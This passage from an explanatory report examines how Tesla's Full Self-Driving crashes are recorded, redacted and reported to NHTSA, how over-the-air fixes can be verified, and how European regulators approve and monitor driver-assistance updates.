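Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised similar concerns in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) on 16 June. They point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile reception can affect which events it captures. If the worst crashes are the most likely to go unrecorded, the statistics will make FSD look safer than it is.

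The senators also object that Tesla's public statistics count a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably makes little difference for crashes into obstacles ahead, since a driver who takes over to avoid one usually has only a few seconds before impact. It matters more when FSD hands over to a confused driver who crashes ten seconds later. The longer window, however, also includes some crashes that the driver caused alone.

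Their complaint that Tesla may redact "all details" of a crash is too strong. Under the order, a maker can claim confidentiality for three fields: the name of the system version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Other fields, such as the model, the month and the type of road, stay public. But without the version and the account, a reader can't tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, or whether the software missed an obstacle or detected it too late.

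Much about a crash can remain unknown even after it is reported. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026, in which a 2021 Model Y ran off the road, crossed the median and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control, and news reports did not mention driver assistance. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but the details are redacted.

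"Engaged" here means that the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or even that the car rejected an attempt to switch it on, so the term doesn't show that the system steered the car off the road. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

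The New Jersey case belongs to a series that Lambert (2026) began in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* by matching known crashes to Tesla's redacted reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026) added more cases in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the cars may have braked when nothing was in the way, or stopped as designed because the driver ignored the warnings.

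When the Washington Post sued for access to redacted crash data, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. That may be a real commercial harm, but outsiders would need the same data to see whether an update had made the cars safer. NHTSA says the law requires it to withhold information that manufacturers properly claim as confidential until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim. Such claims also make its investigations hard to follow. Land Line found in June 2026 that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

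### Correction by software update

Tesla can send a finished correction to cars over the air within days, without a workshop visit. In the United States, the update may be part of a recall or an ordinary software update. In a recall, the maker has to describe the defect, list the affected cars, notify owners and provide a free remedy. With an ordinary update, outsiders may not learn what was wrong or whether the maker has fixed it.

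Several of the red-light incidents in PE25012 happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. A repeatable failure is easier to fix because engineers can test the same junction before and after a change. But if Tesla corrected only the map of that junction, the software could still make the same mistake at similar ones.

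Showing that a general fix works is much harder. Tesla estimated that better degradation detection may have affected three of nine crashes in poor visibility. If the update prevented all three, about six similar crashes would still happen over the same amount of driving. But if the update did nothing and the average stayed at nine, chance alone would produce six or fewer about 21% of the time, so a regulator could not conclude much from a drop from nine to six.

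Tesla can use more frequent events, such as hard braking by the driver, and replay recorded situations with the new software. A replay shows what the new software would do at first, but once the software chooses a different speed from the original car's, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have seen. Engineers can continue in simulation, where the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

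Engineers also have to check that an update hasn't made something else worse. In a modular system, they can change the rule for one kind of traffic light without affecting most other behaviour, but retraining an end-to-end network can change its response to anything. If engineers compare the old and new versions in 200 kinds of situation, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten will appear to have changed even if nothing has. A stricter threshold, such as 1%, removes most of these false alarms, but engineers will also miss some real deterioration.

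Two earlier recalls show that a fix may not last or may not be enough. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars partly because FSD could drive straight on from a turn-only lane and respond inadequately to changes in the speed limit. PE25012 includes new reports of cars going straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla replaced much of FSD's code with a neural network in 2024, so the correction may have been lost with the old code. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it had crashed.

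Fixes are harder to deliver to cars with older hardware. HW4 cars received version 14 of FSD in October 2025, but HW3 cars did not get a compressed version until June 2026. If a fix needs a larger network than HW3 can run, Tesla has to develop a smaller one, restrict FSD on those cars or replace their computers. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla which hardware could receive each change, what evidence it had of the change's effect and, if it did not plan a recall, why not.

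### Market surveillance in Europe

European authorities check some updates before drivers receive them. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a maker must determine whether a change affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, get approval before releasing it. RDW therefore assessed the cut in FSD's speed margin before Tesla sent it to cars. In the United States, a maker can release an update as soon as it considers the update ready. The European procedure lets the authority stop harmful changes, though it can also delay useful ones.

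After approval, the maker has to monitor its system on the road and report to the approval authority. Market-surveillance authorities in each country also test vehicles already on sale. EU law requires at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in a year, so a country with 400,000 registrations has to carry out only ten. Those ten are spread across all makes and all kinds of checks, from emissions to brakes, and are far too few to find a rare failure of obstacle detection. An authority that finds a serious problem can order a correction or a recall, and the European Commission can fine the maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

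The public can see less of this process in Europe than in America. Europe has no public database of crashes with Level 2 systems engaged, and Popa points out that the Dutch approval file for FSD is sealed. Outsiders are also less assured of an answer. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, whereas RDW told Johanna.be only that it would consider the group's report in its monitoring. RDW could require Tesla to correct the wrong speed limits in Brussels, but residents of those streets might never learn what caused the errors.
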